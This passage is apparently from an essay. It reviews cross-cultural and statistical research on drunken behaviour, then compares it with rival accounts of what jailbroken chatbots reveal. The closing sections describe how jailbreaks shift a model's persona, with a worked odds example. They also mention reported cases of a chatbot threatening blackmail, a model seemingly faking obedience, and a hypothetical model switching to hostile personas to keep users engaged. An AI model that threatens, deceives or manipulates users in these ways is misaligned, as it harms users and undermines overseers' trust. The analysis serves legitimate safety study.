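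MacAndrew answered that the book already allowed for this in its chapter on limits, and that a generalization could acceptably have loopholes for the real world. This answer is too easy, because any forgiven offense can be counted as within the time out and any punished one as beyond its limits. An observer can test the idea only by asking sober people beforehand which offenses they will excuse, and then seeing whether drunk people keep to those.

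Peele writes that drunken misbehavior is rarest in cultures that do not accept drunkenness as an excuse, and gives Jewish and Chinese communities as examples. We would expect this if the excuse encouraged misconduct. But people may also find it easier to condemn drunken misconduct when their friends and relatives rarely commit it.

### Learning drunkenness from Europeans

Before Europeans arrived, the peoples of most of North America and the Pacific islands had no alcohol. Europeans often claimed that Native Americans became violent on "firewater" because of some inborn weakness. MacAndrew and Edgerton argued that Native Americans had no customs of their own for drunkenness, so they copied the traders and frontiersmen who brought them alcohol, many of whom were rowdy when drunk and blamed the drink. As evidence, they cited early accounts in which people new to alcohol drank it without violence.

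Marshall thought that Europeans had exported the excuse of drunkenness along with the drunken behavior. Mexico is a useful case because people there had been drinking pulque long before the Spanish conquest. The historian William Taylor, who studied colonial Mexican villages, found evidence that villagers had not treated drunkenness as an excuse until they took the idea from the Spaniards. By the late colonial period, many Indians in central Mexico were adopting the Spanish view that alcohol could destroy a person's judgment and cause crime by itself. Even then, drunken violence was rare at village festivals and harvest rites, despite heavy drinking, and much more common in taverns. Taylor's evidence is biased because defendants who blamed alcohol in court had legal advice and hoped for a lighter sentence, so some may not have believed what they were saying.

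On Tahiti, drunken conduct changed more than once after European contact. According to Lemert, the behavior of Tahitians who drank European spirits at first resembled time out. Fairly soon, drunkenness and prostitution were confined to a few ports where sailors came ashore. Inland, men drank home brew in the bush and controlled themselves, partly because they were breaking the law and feared the police. On Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, men and women at first drank together at large parties. Older people told Lemert that this had led to too much adultery and too many illegitimate children, so a man in one village began a movement to exclude women, and other villages followed. Lemert complained that calling the earlier behavior "time out" does not explain why it ended. A simpler explanation for the Tahitian case is that the home brew was weaker than the spirits it replaced.

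Joy Leland, another anthropologist at the conference, had never been fully satisfied with the idea that Native Americans learned drunkenness from frontiersmen, because it does not explain where the frontiersmen learned it or why the behavior continued long after they had gone. A fairly good answer to the second question is that children learn from drunken adults in their own community. A Teton Sioux man told a researcher that when he first drank beer, at 14, he threw away his hat on the way home because he had seen drunks do that. The idea that alcohol releases suppressed desires does not plausibly explain this behavior.

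The harder problem is that Europeans, besides introducing alcohol and setting bad examples, also brought epidemics and took people's land. Native Americans may have become more violent when drunk over the following generations because they had more to be angry about, and a supporter of the release account could say that alcohol released that anger. Ruling this out would require good descriptions of how people behaved the first few times they drank, before they had suffered much harm, and such descriptions are scarce.

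### How reliable the field reports are

MacAndrew and Edgerton chose cases that supported their argument. Marshall found nothing in the next decade's field studies to contradict them, but he was openly trying to add to their evidence. One well-described exception is still enough to refute a universal claim, however the researcher found it. The Camba can serve as a counterexample to the claim that alcohol makes every people violent, even if they are very unusual. But selected cases cannot show how common orderly heavy drinking is, or how often drunken conduct matches local beliefs about alcohol.

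Missionaries and travelers wrote many of the older reports, and few of them spoke the local language well. A missionary campaigning against the liquor trade had reason to dwell on the worst drunken behavior, and a trader had reason to describe his customers as contented. These problems weaken the claim that drunken conduct changed over the centuries, especially the account of how Native Americans learned how to behave when drunk. They weaken the claim that conduct differs between occasions much less, because researchers such as Bunzel, Westermeyer and Marshall observed those differences themselves.

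Ethnographers also rarely measure how much people drink. Fagan (1990), in *Intoxication and Aggression*, cites evidence that intoxication and aggression have little or no connection in some cultures. But he points out that ethnographers, who pay close attention to settings and expectations, cannot control conditions as experimenters do. Without measurements, nobody can show that two peoples drank the same amount and behaved differently. In several reports, however, the people who drank more were more peaceful, the opposite of what we would expect if alcohol's chemical effects alone explained their behavior. Camba men stayed peaceful while drinking until they passed out. Mandelbaum notes that Aleuts became surly on fairly small amounts of a fairly mild drink. For the dose to explain this difference, the observers would have had to be badly wrong about both peoples.

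Some populations might also be more sensitive to alcohol than others. MacAndrew and Edgerton assumed alcohol acts on all human bodies in the same way. Against the idea of inherited differences, they argued that the people of Ifaluk, a small Pacific atoll, drank differently from closely related neighbors. Marshall, who knew the region well, said this contrast did not hold up, and in 1981 he considered the research on inherited sensitivity still inconclusive. Inherited differences could complicate comparisons between peoples, including the one between the Camba and the Aleuts, but they cannot explain why a Chippewa drinker was restrained in one bar and rowdy in another on the same night.

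This evidence does not rule out an effect of alcohol itself. Cindy Ehlers, who worked at an alcohol research center, told the conference that people who become violent when drunk may react similarly to the tranquilizers Valium and Librium, even the first time they take them. Morphine also makes people feel very different, she said, but no culture seems to regard it as a drug that removes inhibitions. If people could attach any behavior to any altered state, some culture should have come to see morphine that way. Room replied that a tranquilizer may feel enough like alcohol for people to respond with their learned drunken behavior. Marshall completely agreed with Ehlers that the drug might have some effect of its own, and hoped that researchers would eventually work out how large it is.

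### Whether ethnographers overlook drinking problems

In 1984 Room accused ethnographers of "problem deflation", meaning that they reported fewer and milder drinking problems than there really were. He and later critics suggested several reasons. Many anthropologists set out to explain how a society maintains order, so they tend to notice how drinking brings people together. They may also romanticize the people they live with, and they often do not check their impressions against health surveys, which might reveal harm that a visitor would not see.

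Heath wrote that hangovers, hallucinations and addiction were unknown among the Camba. Khwaja Hasan, an anthropologist from Lucknow, objected in a comment on Mandelbaum that culture could hardly change what alcohol does to the liver. No medical survey had shown that heavy Camba drinkers escaped cirrhosis or delirium tremens.

Ethnographers could answer that other alcohol researchers had the opposite bias. Mandelbaum had complained that these researchers focused so much on drunkenness and alcoholism that they could not explain even those. Heath thought many authors had dwelt on spectacular drinking and neglected ordinary drinking at home. Margaret MacKenzie, who had worked on Rarotonga, told the 1981 conference that questions about lost inhibitions reflect an American concern with self-control. In some societies, people may care more about drinking as an occasion for serious talk.

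Ethnographers did report harm from drinking. Marshall described brawls, and Lemert described burns and blindings. Vera Erlich collected material from 305 Yugoslav villages shortly before the Second World War and found excessive drinking, poverty and brutality among Bosnian Muslims, whose religion had traditionally forbidden alcohol. She concluded that severe hardship can overwhelm a culture's rules about drink. Albanian Muslims in Macedonia lived under similar hardship but still did not drink, which she attributed to their less disrupted traditions.

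These answers show that ethnographers did not overlook harm everywhere, but they do not show that any particular report of peaceful drinking is accurate. How much Room's criticism matters depends on which problems the ethnographers missed. Heath could have missed liver disease and still been right that Camba men rarely fought, but if he missed men beating their wives at home after the party, the Camba are not a good example of heavy drinking without disorder. The claim that drunken people keep within limits is also open to doubt, because people who break an incest taboo have good reason to hide it from a visitor.

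Observer bias is a weaker explanation for differences between occasions, because an ethnographer who tended to understate drunken violence should have understated it on every occasion. Marshall reported plenty of it among young men and little among older men. A general bias would not account for that contrast, although he could have missed violence that older men committed in private.

### Studies that code many societies

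Researchers can avoid choosing convenient examples by scoring many societies on the same scales. In 1943 Donald Horton used published reports to rate drinking in 56 tribes. He concluded that people drank more where they were anxious about food shortages, war or contact with a dominant culture, because alcohol relieved the anxiety.

Peter Field criticized Horton's methods and proposed in 1962 that drunkenness depended more on kinship than on fear. People got drunk less where they belonged to permanent, well-organized groups of relatives, presumably because the group controlled its members.

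Mandelbaum doubted both explanations. The Camba drank enormous amounts but did not seem to have any of the anxieties on Horton's list. Some South American peoples with tight kinship groups regularly got drunk, and some African peoples with loose ones did not. In India, certain Rajput and Brahman groups shared nearly all the features Field associated with sobriety, yet the Rajputs drank heavily and the Brahmans abstained. These cases suggest that a society's attitude to drinking has to be part of the explanation, although a few exceptions do not refute a statistical tendency.

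Horton's and Field's main findings are about how much people drink and how drunk they get, while *Drunken Comportment* is about what people do once they are drunk. A study to test the book's argument would have to score fighting and sexual behavior at drinking parties and, separately, what sober people in the same society say alcohol does. It would also need to compare drunken with sober behavior, because people who often fight when drunk may also fight often when sober.

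Such a study would still depend on the original field reports and be affected by any problems the ethnographers missed. Another difficulty, according to Fagan, is that comparative researchers measure aggression by behaviors specific to each culture. The societies also may not be independent cases. If Marshall is right that colonial powers spread their own ideas about drunkenness, then 30 peoples who learned those ideas from the Spanish are closer to one example than to 30. Marshall noticed that villagers in Peru and in Oaxaca, Mexico, both described drinkers as passing through stages named after the monkey, the lion and the pig. In the 1590s, the English writer Thomas Nashe had included the ape, lion and swine in a list of kinds of drunkard. The similarity could be a coincidence, though a surprising one.

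### Whether societies suppress different drives

If the field reports are even roughly right, drunken conduct varies between societies. This variation refutes a uniform release account, in which alcohol releases much the same aggressive and sexual drives that all people normally hold back. If that account were true, drunken people would misbehave in much the same way everywhere.

The evidence could still fit a more flexible release account, in which alcohol always removes restraint but people in different societies have different things to restrain. If one society teaches children to hide their anger and another brings them up to feel little of it, alcohol would make people in the first society violent and leave those in the second calm. The Camba might have been peaceful when drunk because they had little hostility to release. This explains the contrast between the Camba and the young men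 of Truk about as well as the script account does.

The idea that alcohol releases suppressed drives can explain any contrast in drunken conduct if the only evidence for a drive is what people do when drunk. A real test would have to measure what people suppress while sober. At the conference, Marlatt asked whether societies with more controls on behavior made more use of alcohol for time out. MacAndrew answered that the relation "isn't clean at all". Some very repressive societies allowed little or no time out, while in other societies people often broke the rules when sober and broke them constantly when drunk. This counts against the idea that the more people suppress, the worse they behave when drunk. But MacAndrew gave no figures, and people in a repressive society may also behave well when drunk out of fear.

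Differences within a society are a greater problem for the flexible account. It would have to explain why a Chippewa drinker's anger came and went as he moved between bars. If he was angry all evening but hid it in the white bar because he had a stronger reason to do so there, then alcohol had not removed his ability to restrain himself. The incest taboo raises a similar difficulty. Drunk people might obey it with close relatives because they feel no desire for people they grew up with, but that would not explain why they also obey it with distant relatives whom only a complicated rule forbids.

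People may still express real drives when they are drunk. The Salish drinkers who took revenge had real grievances, which they had remembered for years while sober. Alcohol may have weakened their restraint, or they may have waited until they were drunk because that was when people in their community settled scores. An ethnographer watching them fight could not tell which, because the men had really been drinking and everyone there knew it.

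## Comparisons of drinking and violence across countries

Researchers can use surveys and official statistics, which cover whole countries, to ask whether drinking leads to more violence in some places than in others, and whether the difference corresponds to local beliefs about alcohol. An anthropologist's study of a single village gives a closer view but can't show how typical that village is.

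Room (2001), in *Intoxication and bad behaviour*, accepted that drunken conduct varies between cultures, as *Drunken Comportment* had argued, and asked what lies behind the variation. He discussed four factors:

- whether people treat alcohol as an ordinary part of daily life or as something special;
- how far a society regards drunkenness as a time out;
- why some societies do not hold drinkers responsible for misconduct they could have foreseen;
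- who pretends to be drunk, and when.

Societies that treat drunkenness as a time out differ in how completely they think drink changes a person. Some compare drunkenness to possession by a spirit, which would mean the drinker is hardly the one acting. Room saw a secular version of this idea in Canadian court decisions that extreme intoxication may be "akin to automatism", a state in which the body acts without conscious control. Countries still disagree about this defense. According to *Self-induced extreme intoxication akin to automatism* (Curry, Rezaei Ardani and Quinn, 2024), American courts have sometimes treated such cases as a form of insanity. British courts may accept the defense for crimes that require specific intent, but they also consider whether the defendant knew the risk.

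It is odd for people to excuse drunks if they also believe that drinking leads to violence, because a man who knows he fights when drunk could have stayed sober. Room wrote that drunkenness has some value as an excuse in English-speaking and similar societies, but is not a very good one. He thought other cultures had reached similar compromises.

He also thought that people pretend to be drunk fairly often, and that this shows where alcohol works best as an excuse. The weaker side tends to do it when two cultures meet, and so do young people where their elders have more authority. The young men on Truk who attacked someone after a single drink fit this description.

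### Wet and dry societies

Researchers often call a society "wet" if people drink frequently but moderately, such as a glass or two of wine with dinner, and "dry" if they drink less often but mean to get drunk when they do. The usual examples are Mediterranean countries for wet societies and Nordic and eastern European countries for dry ones. This difference could matter for the script account because people who keep alcohol for special occasions may find it easier to treat drinking as a time out.

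The two labels combine how often people drink, how drunk they get and what they think of alcohol, and these do not always go together. According to *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, a comparison of English and Swedish adolescents, one in three British youths drinks every week, compared with one in ten Swedish youths. Frequent drinking is typical of a wet culture, but British teenagers also get drunk more often than Swedish ones. Turkish teenagers rarely drink, and few of them get drunk.

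The terms "wet" and "dry" can mislead people who compare continents. In American research, "wet" states have more heavy drinking sessions than "dry" ones, while in Europe the pattern is roughly the reverse. National drinking habits also change over time. *Linking Science to Policy* describes the European Comparative Alcohol Study, which covered 15 countries from 1950 to 1995 and found that national differences in how much and what people drank had narrowed, mostly before the mid-1970s.

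Even an accurate label would be only indirect evidence of what people believe about drunkenness, so Room called for studies that directly compare what people in different cultures expect from intoxication.

### Alcohol sales and homicide

If alcohol causes violence, a country should have more violence in years when people buy more alcohol. Rossow tested this in *Alcohol and homicide* (2001), using data from 14 European countries for 1950 to 1995. She compared yearly changes in alcohol sales with yearly changes in the homicide rate. Lasting differences between countries, such as stricter gun laws, cannot by themselves produce a link between these changes.

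Alcohol sales and homicide rose and fell together to a statistically significant degree in five of the 14 countries. Many of these countries have few homicides, so chance can easily hide a link in any one of them. When Rossow pooled the countries by region, she found a significant link in every region. According to *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, each extra liter of alcohol per person was associated with an estimated 12.4% more homicides in the north, 8.5% in the central countries and 5.5% in the south. Later estimates for other countries fall within this range. *The Relationship between Alcohol and Violence*, a campaign group's digest of journal papers, puts the increase at 8% in Australia and 9% in the United States.

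Rossow nevertheless estimated that alcohol accounted for a similar fraction of homicides in all three regions. Southern Europeans drank more, which can offset the smaller increase in homicide associated with each liter. Suppose people drink 14 liters a year in a southern country and 6.5 in a northern one. If each liter raises homicide by the regional percentage, and these increases compound, alcohol accounts for about 53% of homicides in both countries.

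Beer sales were associated with homicide rates in all three regions, but wine sales were only in the south, where wine was the traditional drink. Wine contains the same alcohol everywhere, so its chemistry cannot explain this difference. Southerners may have drunk wine on many kinds of occasions, including ones that ended in fights, while northerners mostly drank it with dinner. Rossow took the result to suggest that the effect of a particular drink depends on the drinking culture.

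Sales figures cannot show whether homicide offenders, their victims, or other people drank the extra liter.

### Binge drinking as an explanation

The script account could explain the steeper link in the north, since northerners might have learned that drunk people are violent, but so could a difference in how people drink. A liter of pure alcohol is about 56 standard American drinks. A southerner might have one with dinner on 56 evenings and never get drunk, while a northerner might have eight on each of seven Saturdays and get drunk every time. If drunkenness leads to violence in both places, each liter will cause more violence in the north, whatever people there believe.

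This does not require northerners to get drunk more often overall. *The Declining Trend in Adolescent Drinking* uses school surveys covering 20 years to compare teenagers in Iceland, Finland, Norway and Sweden with those in France and Italy. The average number of heavy drinking sessions did not differ much between countries, but Nordic teenagers drank less between heavy sessions, so those sessions made up a larger part of their drinking.

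Deaths from accidents support this explanation. *Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus* describes an analysis of 14 European Union countries over the same period, 1950 to 1995, in which extra drinking also increased accident deaths most in the north. Drunk people can fall down the stairs whether or not they believe that alcohol makes them aggressive. Some recklessness may be learned, if young men think that a drunk man ought to show off, but poor balance and slow reactions must explain many of these deaths.

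According to *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences*, a study of young Norwegian men, drinking in Norway increased greatly in the 1990s and early 2000s without a matching increase in harm. Most of the extra alcohol was wine, which people often drank with meals on weekdays. We would expect this if the harm comes mainly from heavy drinking sessions.

Belief may still matter, because people who expect drunkenness to give them a time out have a reason to get drunk. Their beliefs would then cause some of the violence by making them drink more in one sitting. A researcher who compared only people who had drunk the same amount would miss this effect.

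In the former Soviet Union, drinking changed much faster than beliefs about it probably did. *Persistently high impact of alcohol use on fatal violence in Lithuania* cites Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign of the 1980s as the best-documented case there of a policy that reduced violent deaths. In Lithuania, alcohol still had a large effect on fatal violence between 2004 and 2019, although the government had tightened its alcohol policies. The success of Gorbachev's campaign shows that less drinking can mean less violence even if people keep their old ideas about drunkenness. This is consistent with the script account, since people who stay sober do not act drunk.

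### Drinking and fights among European teenagers

By surveying individuals, researchers can check whether the people who drink are also the ones who fight. In 2003 a large European school survey asked pupils aged 15 and 16 about both. In *Impact of Drinking Pattern on Alcohol-Related Violence Among Adolescents*, Bye and Rossow (2010) used the answers from 13 countries and divided the countries into three groups by the share of drinking that led to intoxication. Pupils reported more alcohol-related aggression in countries where that share was higher.

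Felson, Savolainen and colleagues (2011), in *The Cultural Context of Adolescent Drinking and Violence in 30 European Countries*, objected that this could be a coincidence of two high rates. In a country where teenagers drink a lot, many will have been drinking before any kind of event, including a fight. They used the same survey, with up to 84,070 pupils, to try to isolate the effect of alcohol.

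Teenagers who drink a lot also fight more when sober, perhaps because they have less self-control or spend more time out with friends. Drinking cannot have caused the sober fights, so Felson and colleagues measured how strongly drinking was associated with fights that pupils did not blame on alcohol, and subtracted this from the association between drinking and all fights.

In Finland, pupils who had drunk at least six times in the past month had 4.18 times the odds of ever having been in a fight, compared with pupils who had not drunk. The odds ratio for fights not blamed on alcohol was 2.14, a difference of 2.04. The differences for the two groups of lighter drinkers were 0.36 and 1.18, and the three add up to a total score of 3.58 for Finland. Greece scored only 0.16, so nearly all of the link between drinking and fighting there was probably due to factors other than alcohol.

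The table gives two average scores for each region, the first for all drinking and the second only for drinking to the point of feeling drunk. The last column shows how many pupils thought heavy drinking influences violent crime "considerably" or "quite a lot".

| Region | Drunk in past month | Score for drinking | Score for drunkenness | Believe in a strong link with violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
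| **Nordic** | 41.6% | 2.24 | 1.57 | 72.0% |
| **Eastern Europe** | 31.3% | 1.60 | 1.46 | 62.0% |
| **Central Europe** | 35.8% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 64.1% |
| **Mediterranean** | 20.7% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 72.6% |
| **Turkey** | 7.6% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 86.9% |

Binge drinking explains part of this pattern. Scores for drinking were generally higher in countries where more pupils got drunk (correlation 0.46). But central Europeans had much lower scores than eastern Europeans, despite getting drunk slightly more often. Danish pupils were more than twice as likely as Icelandic ones to have been drunk in the past month, but the two countries had almost the same score. Even when Felson and colleagues looked only at drunkenness, they found a much larger effect in the north and east than around the Mediterranean.

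Teenagers in different countries might mean different things by "drunk". Felson and colleagues compared how many drinks pupils thought it would take to get them drunk and found similar answers across regions. This is some evidence that the pupils meant the same thing, but nobody measured their blood alcohol, and six drinks over a long meal have less effect than six in an hour.

A more serious problem is that the scores depend on pupils' own explanations of their fights. If Finns blame alcohol for a fight that Greeks would blame on an insult, Finland will score higher even if alcohol has the same effect in both countries. Felson and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that ignored the reasons pupils gave. Drunkenness was still more strongly associated with fighting in the north and east, but the difference was much smaller. Their published coefficients imply that each step up the scale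 of how often pupils got drunk multiplied the odds of having fought by about 1.58 in Mediterranean countries and 1.75 in Nordic ones.

Even this gap may partly reflect how little Nordic teenagers fight otherwise. Among pupils who got drunk equally often, those in Nordic countries were less likely to have fought than those around the Mediterranean. The same percentage-point increase in fighting produces a larger odds ratio when it starts from a lower level. For example, a rise from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.71, compared with 1.5 for a rise from 40% to 50%.

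Felson and colleagues suggest that the setting explains some of the difference. Among pupils who had drunk heavily the last time they drank, 69.5% of Nordic pupils had been in someone else's home, compared with 19.0% of Mediterranean pupils. Three-quarters of the Mediterranean pupils had been in a bar, club or restaurant, compared with about a fifth of the Nordic pupils. Felson and colleagues assume that teenagers drink at a friend's house when the parents are away, so there is no adult to stop a quarrel, and the friends who might have stepped in are drunk too. This is plausible, but they could not test it, because the survey asked where pupils had last been drinking and whether they had ever been in a fight.

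### Beliefs about alcohol in different countries

According to the simplest version of the script account, alcohol should lead to more violence where more people believe it does. In 2002, Room and Bullock tested whether such beliefs explain why alcohol's role in violence differs between northern and southern Europe. Felson and colleagues report that Room and Bullock found no support for this explanation. They also cite Lindman and Lang's *The Alcohol-Aggression Stereotype* (1994), which compared beliefs about alcohol and aggression across cultures.

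The school survey supports the same conclusion. Nordic and Mediterranean pupils were almost equally likely to believe that heavy drinking is strongly linked to violent crime, although their scores for the effect of drinking differed widely. This belief was most common in Turkey, which had the lowest score, and least common in eastern Europe, which had the second highest.

This is a problem for the simple version, but the question tested the script account poorly because it asked about the effect of heavy drinking on violent crime in general. A Greek pupil thinking of strangers in the news might say that heavy drinking causes a lot of crime, and still not expect to hit anyone after drinking with friends. In Turkey, most of the pupils who answered had not drunk in the past month, so they were describing other people. Felson and colleagues acknowledge that people more readily believe that alcohol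 affects others than that it affects themselves, but see no reason why this should vary by country.

The survey also did not ask whether pupils would excuse a drunk who started a fight. Two societies could agree that alcohol makes people violent but differ in whether they excuse drunken violence. MacAndrew and Edgerton's theory predicts more drunken violence in the society that excuses it.

### Whether people accept drink as an excuse

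The most detailed surveys on this question come from Sweden. Tryggvesson and Bullock (2006), in *Is It a Fight or Are They Just Drunk?*, interviewed 1,004 people aged 16 to 25 by telephone. The interviewers described a man who becomes violent after another man provokes him, then asked how much the attacker was to blame and how likely it was that someone would report him to the police.

Drunkenness reduced the blame only under some conditions, mainly when the violence was more severe. A serious attack by an ordinary man needs an excuse, while a shove after a provocation hardly does. In his dissertation on this research, *Freedom in a bottle*, Tryggvesson argues that alcohol makes the attacker look less deviant and the act less severe.

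Men in the survey also found it more acceptable to hit someone who was drunk, which suggests that alcohol can count against a person as well as excuse him.

Tryggvesson (2004), in *The Ambiguous Excuse*, also held eight group discussions with 47 young Swedes, whose average age was 19. They said that one should not use alcohol as an excuse, but that they did so themselves and thought others accepted it. This is close to Room's description of drunkenness as an excuse that works but not very well. Tryggvesson wrote that when a situation called for alcohol, young people's expectations "almost turned water into beer".

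These results show that the excuse exists in a country where drinking has a fairly strong effect on teenagers' fights. They cannot show whether Swedes accept it more readily than Greeks or Italians do, because nobody asked Greeks or Italians about the same situations. Even if Swedes do accept it more readily, the excuse might be a result of drunken violence rather than a cause. People who often have to put up with friends and relatives fighting when drunk may find it convenient to blame the alcohol.

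### Other differences between countries

Countries differ in many other ways that affect violence. *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence* cites a comparison in which 24.0% of adolescents in the English city of Peterborough had hit someone in the past year, compared with 9.9% in the Swedish city of Eskilstuna. Drinking alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because Britain's score for the effect of drinking in the school survey was 1.15, lower than Sweden's 2.01. British teenagers also fight more for reasons unrelated to alcohol.

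The kind of person who drinks also differs across countries. About 82% of Danish pupils had drunk in the past month, compared with 37% of Icelandic ones. Where few teenagers drink, those who do may be unusually rebellious. Felson and colleagues checked for this by comparing how strongly drinking correlated with fighting while sober in each region, and found no regional differences. That makes this explanation less likely for their results, but it does not rule out a rebellious minority who misbehave only when drunk.

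Differences in policing could affect comparisons between countries. Officers who patrol bars may stop arguments before anyone throws a punch, and police in some countries record more minor assaults than in others. Differences in recording affect homicide figures less, since police record most killings.

Researchers who compare countries at only one point in time cannot separate these influences from belief, setting or how much people drink per occasion. Changes within a country may be more useful. Drinking has continued to change since the 2003 survey. *The Declining Trend in Adolescent Drinking* reports that the share of Nordic teenagers who had drunk in the past month fell by at least half over 20 years. *Cultural variations in conceptualization of excessive drinking among young adults* reports that drinking patterns in Denmark, Estonia and Italy are becoming more alike, but young adults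 there still have different ideas of what counts as excessive drinking and what intoxication means.

If young Italians begin to drink as much at a time as Danes, in similar places, but keep their own ideas about drunkenness, the script account predicts that they will still fight less than Danes when drunk. The impairment account predicts that the difference will shrink. Room thought that the way people in a society behave when drunk can change, and has in the past, but only when the society itself changes substantially.

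## Competing accounts of what a jailbroken model shows

When a jailbreak gets a polite chatbot to produce threats or racist abuse, many people conclude that they have seen what it is really like. This release view holds that post-training hides the model's real character and a jailbreak reveals it, much as *in vino veritas* holds that drink reveals a person's. The role-play view is closer to the script account of drunkenness. It holds that the input has given the model a different part to play, and that this part is no more its real character than the polite one was.

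### The mask

AI researchers often illustrate the release view with a drawing of a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the AI firm AE Studio wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that they had easily got GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to produce vile output. Al-Sibai, in *This Machine Hates*, describes this as summoning shoggoths from within the model.

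Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful case in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They distinguish between an AI that deeply wants to help people and one with stranger drives that happen to produce helpful behavior under ordinary conditions. Both would act the same in most conversations, so people can't tell them apart by their ordinary good behavior. People also can't rely on a model's statements that it is friendly, because developers trained it to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes. Humans did so reliably until they invented birth control. To learn what a model will pursue, people therefore have to watch it in strange and stressful situations, many of which jailbreaks provide. Skilled users often find a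 jailbreak within hours of a model's release, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, no company has managed to prevent this.

This argument does not require the jailbroken character to be the real one. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and if she did, her predictions would get worse because she might confuse one drunk with another. Similarly, they argue, a large language model (LLM) can learn to produce kind or angry words without becoming kind or angry. They think both its good and its evil behavior are a mask over something unknown and not very human.

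The comparison counts against both the simple release view and trusting the Assistant. If kind words are poor evidence that a model is kind, threats made after a jailbreak are also poor evidence that it is hostile.

In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, two invented characters dispute what the actress shows about safety. Simplicia, the optimist, says it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that her performance doesn't show her aims. A con man, for example, may repay five dollars so that people will trust him with more. Jailbreaks weaken Simplicia's reassurance, because a jailbroken model does not stay in character.

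One reader who commented on the forum post *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT* argued that if malicious inputs can derail a model so easily, it was never really aligned, meaning inclined to act as people intend. The reader added that someone who gets an AI to admit that it will kill people has revealed its goals.

The reader was largely right about safety. A man who hits people whenever he drinks is dangerous to drink with, whether alcohol releases his anger or he is acting as he thinks drunk men act. A model that users can easily steer into harmful behavior is also unsafe wherever someone may want to do so. But such a model need not have a hidden goal. If it goes along with whoever is talking to it, it may have no steady goal. Jailbreakers can also try many inputs and publish only the ones that work, so their successes do not show how the model usually behaves.

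### A different part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, reject the idea of a hidden self. They start from the base model, which only continues text. To make a simple chatbot, developers put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's words, and the model continues the assistant's lines. The conversation becomes part of the text the model continues. As it grows, it can extend or override the original description, so a user can steer the model into a very different role, even by accident.

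Models learn these roles from their training text, which includes many novels and screenplays featuring rejected lovers or AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for them or threatened them with blackmail, both of which are familiar scenes in fiction.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate their view that a chatbot has no underlying self. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. If so, there is no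 single true character for a jailbreak to uncover. They acknowledge that a model could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes. A model that reasons privately before it replies might commit to a plan in the same way.

They accept that a jailbreak shows something true about the base model, which can portray disagreeable characters because it learned from text that covers all kinds of human behavior. But they consider it a mistake to infer "an entity with its own agenda". The forum post makes a similar point by comparing each character, including the careful assistant and the foul-mouthed rebel, to a flat image of a solid object rather than the object itself.

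Jailbreaks can do harm even if the role-play view is right. The young men on Truk who fought after one drink may have been following a script, but they still hurt people. Similarly, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* warns that once a model can affect the world, for instance by sending email, it matters much less whether it is acting for itself or playing a character who does.

The 2023 argument is weakened by its focus on base models, since people jailbreak models that have been through post-training, which might have added goals. The view is also hard to test. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, point out that a good portrayal of an agent looks much like a real agent, and that researchers often disagree about what the role-play view predicts. In one experiment, a model seemed to fake obedience. Some used the role-play view to argue that the model was portraying a deceiver, while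 others used it to argue that the model was switching between two characters, neither of whom was faking anything. The role-play view, like the flexible release account of drunkenness, can explain the same behavior in incompatible ways, so it needs to be more specific before evidence can count for or against it.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's maker, Anthropic, propose a more detailed version of the role-play view. They argue that a model learns to portray many personas while learning to predict text, and that post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and wishes, as readers do with characters in a novel, without attributing them to the model that portrays it.

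The base model has a probability distribution over personas that the Assistant might be, and each post-training example works as evidence about which one it is. An example of the Assistant politely refusing a dangerous request shifts probability from personas who would comply to personas who would refuse. The result of post-training is still a distribution, so the text of a later conversation can shift it again.

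An invented example shows how this could produce a jailbreak. Suppose that after post-training, a model treats a careful Assistant as 999 times as probable as a reckless one. A user then enters text that is 10,000 times as likely to appear in a conversation with a reckless Assistant as in one with a careful Assistant. The odds are now 10,000 to 999 in favor of the reckless one, or a probability of about 91%. Post-training still affects the odds, but the new evidence outweighs it. The calculation doesn't assume that the model wanted to be reckless. *The Persona Selection Model* explains one kind of jailbreak this way, as the result of overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request.

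Berger and Dung describe the theory as a version of the role-play view that makes claims about a model's inner workings, because under it, internal representations of characters cause the behavior. The theory also differs from the 2023 version in leaving open whether the model has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities, and the table lists four of them with what each would imply about a jailbreak.

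| View | Where the goals lie | What a jailbreak could show |
|---|---|---|
| **Masked shoggoth** | The model has alien goals and portrays the Assistant to serve them | The model's own goals, or just another mask |
| **Actor** | A humanlike persona with goals of its own portrays the Assistant | The character of the actor behind the Assistant |
| **Router** | A simple mechanism chooses the persona, and its choices can serve a goal that no persona has | A different persona, but never an unmasked model |
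| **Operating system** | The model runs a simulation, and only the characters in it have goals | A different character, or a fault in the simulation |

The actor view most resembles the release account of drunkenness, because the actor behind the Assistant would have a humanlike psychology. Marks and colleagues give the example of an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors. A faithful actor would set such wishes aside while in character, but a jailbreak might make him break character.

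On the router view, the bad behavior belongs to the persona, but the choice of persona may still reflect a tendency of the model. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch personas until the user responds, although none of the personas has the goal of engaging users. A hostile persona could then appear because hostility had kept earlier users talking.

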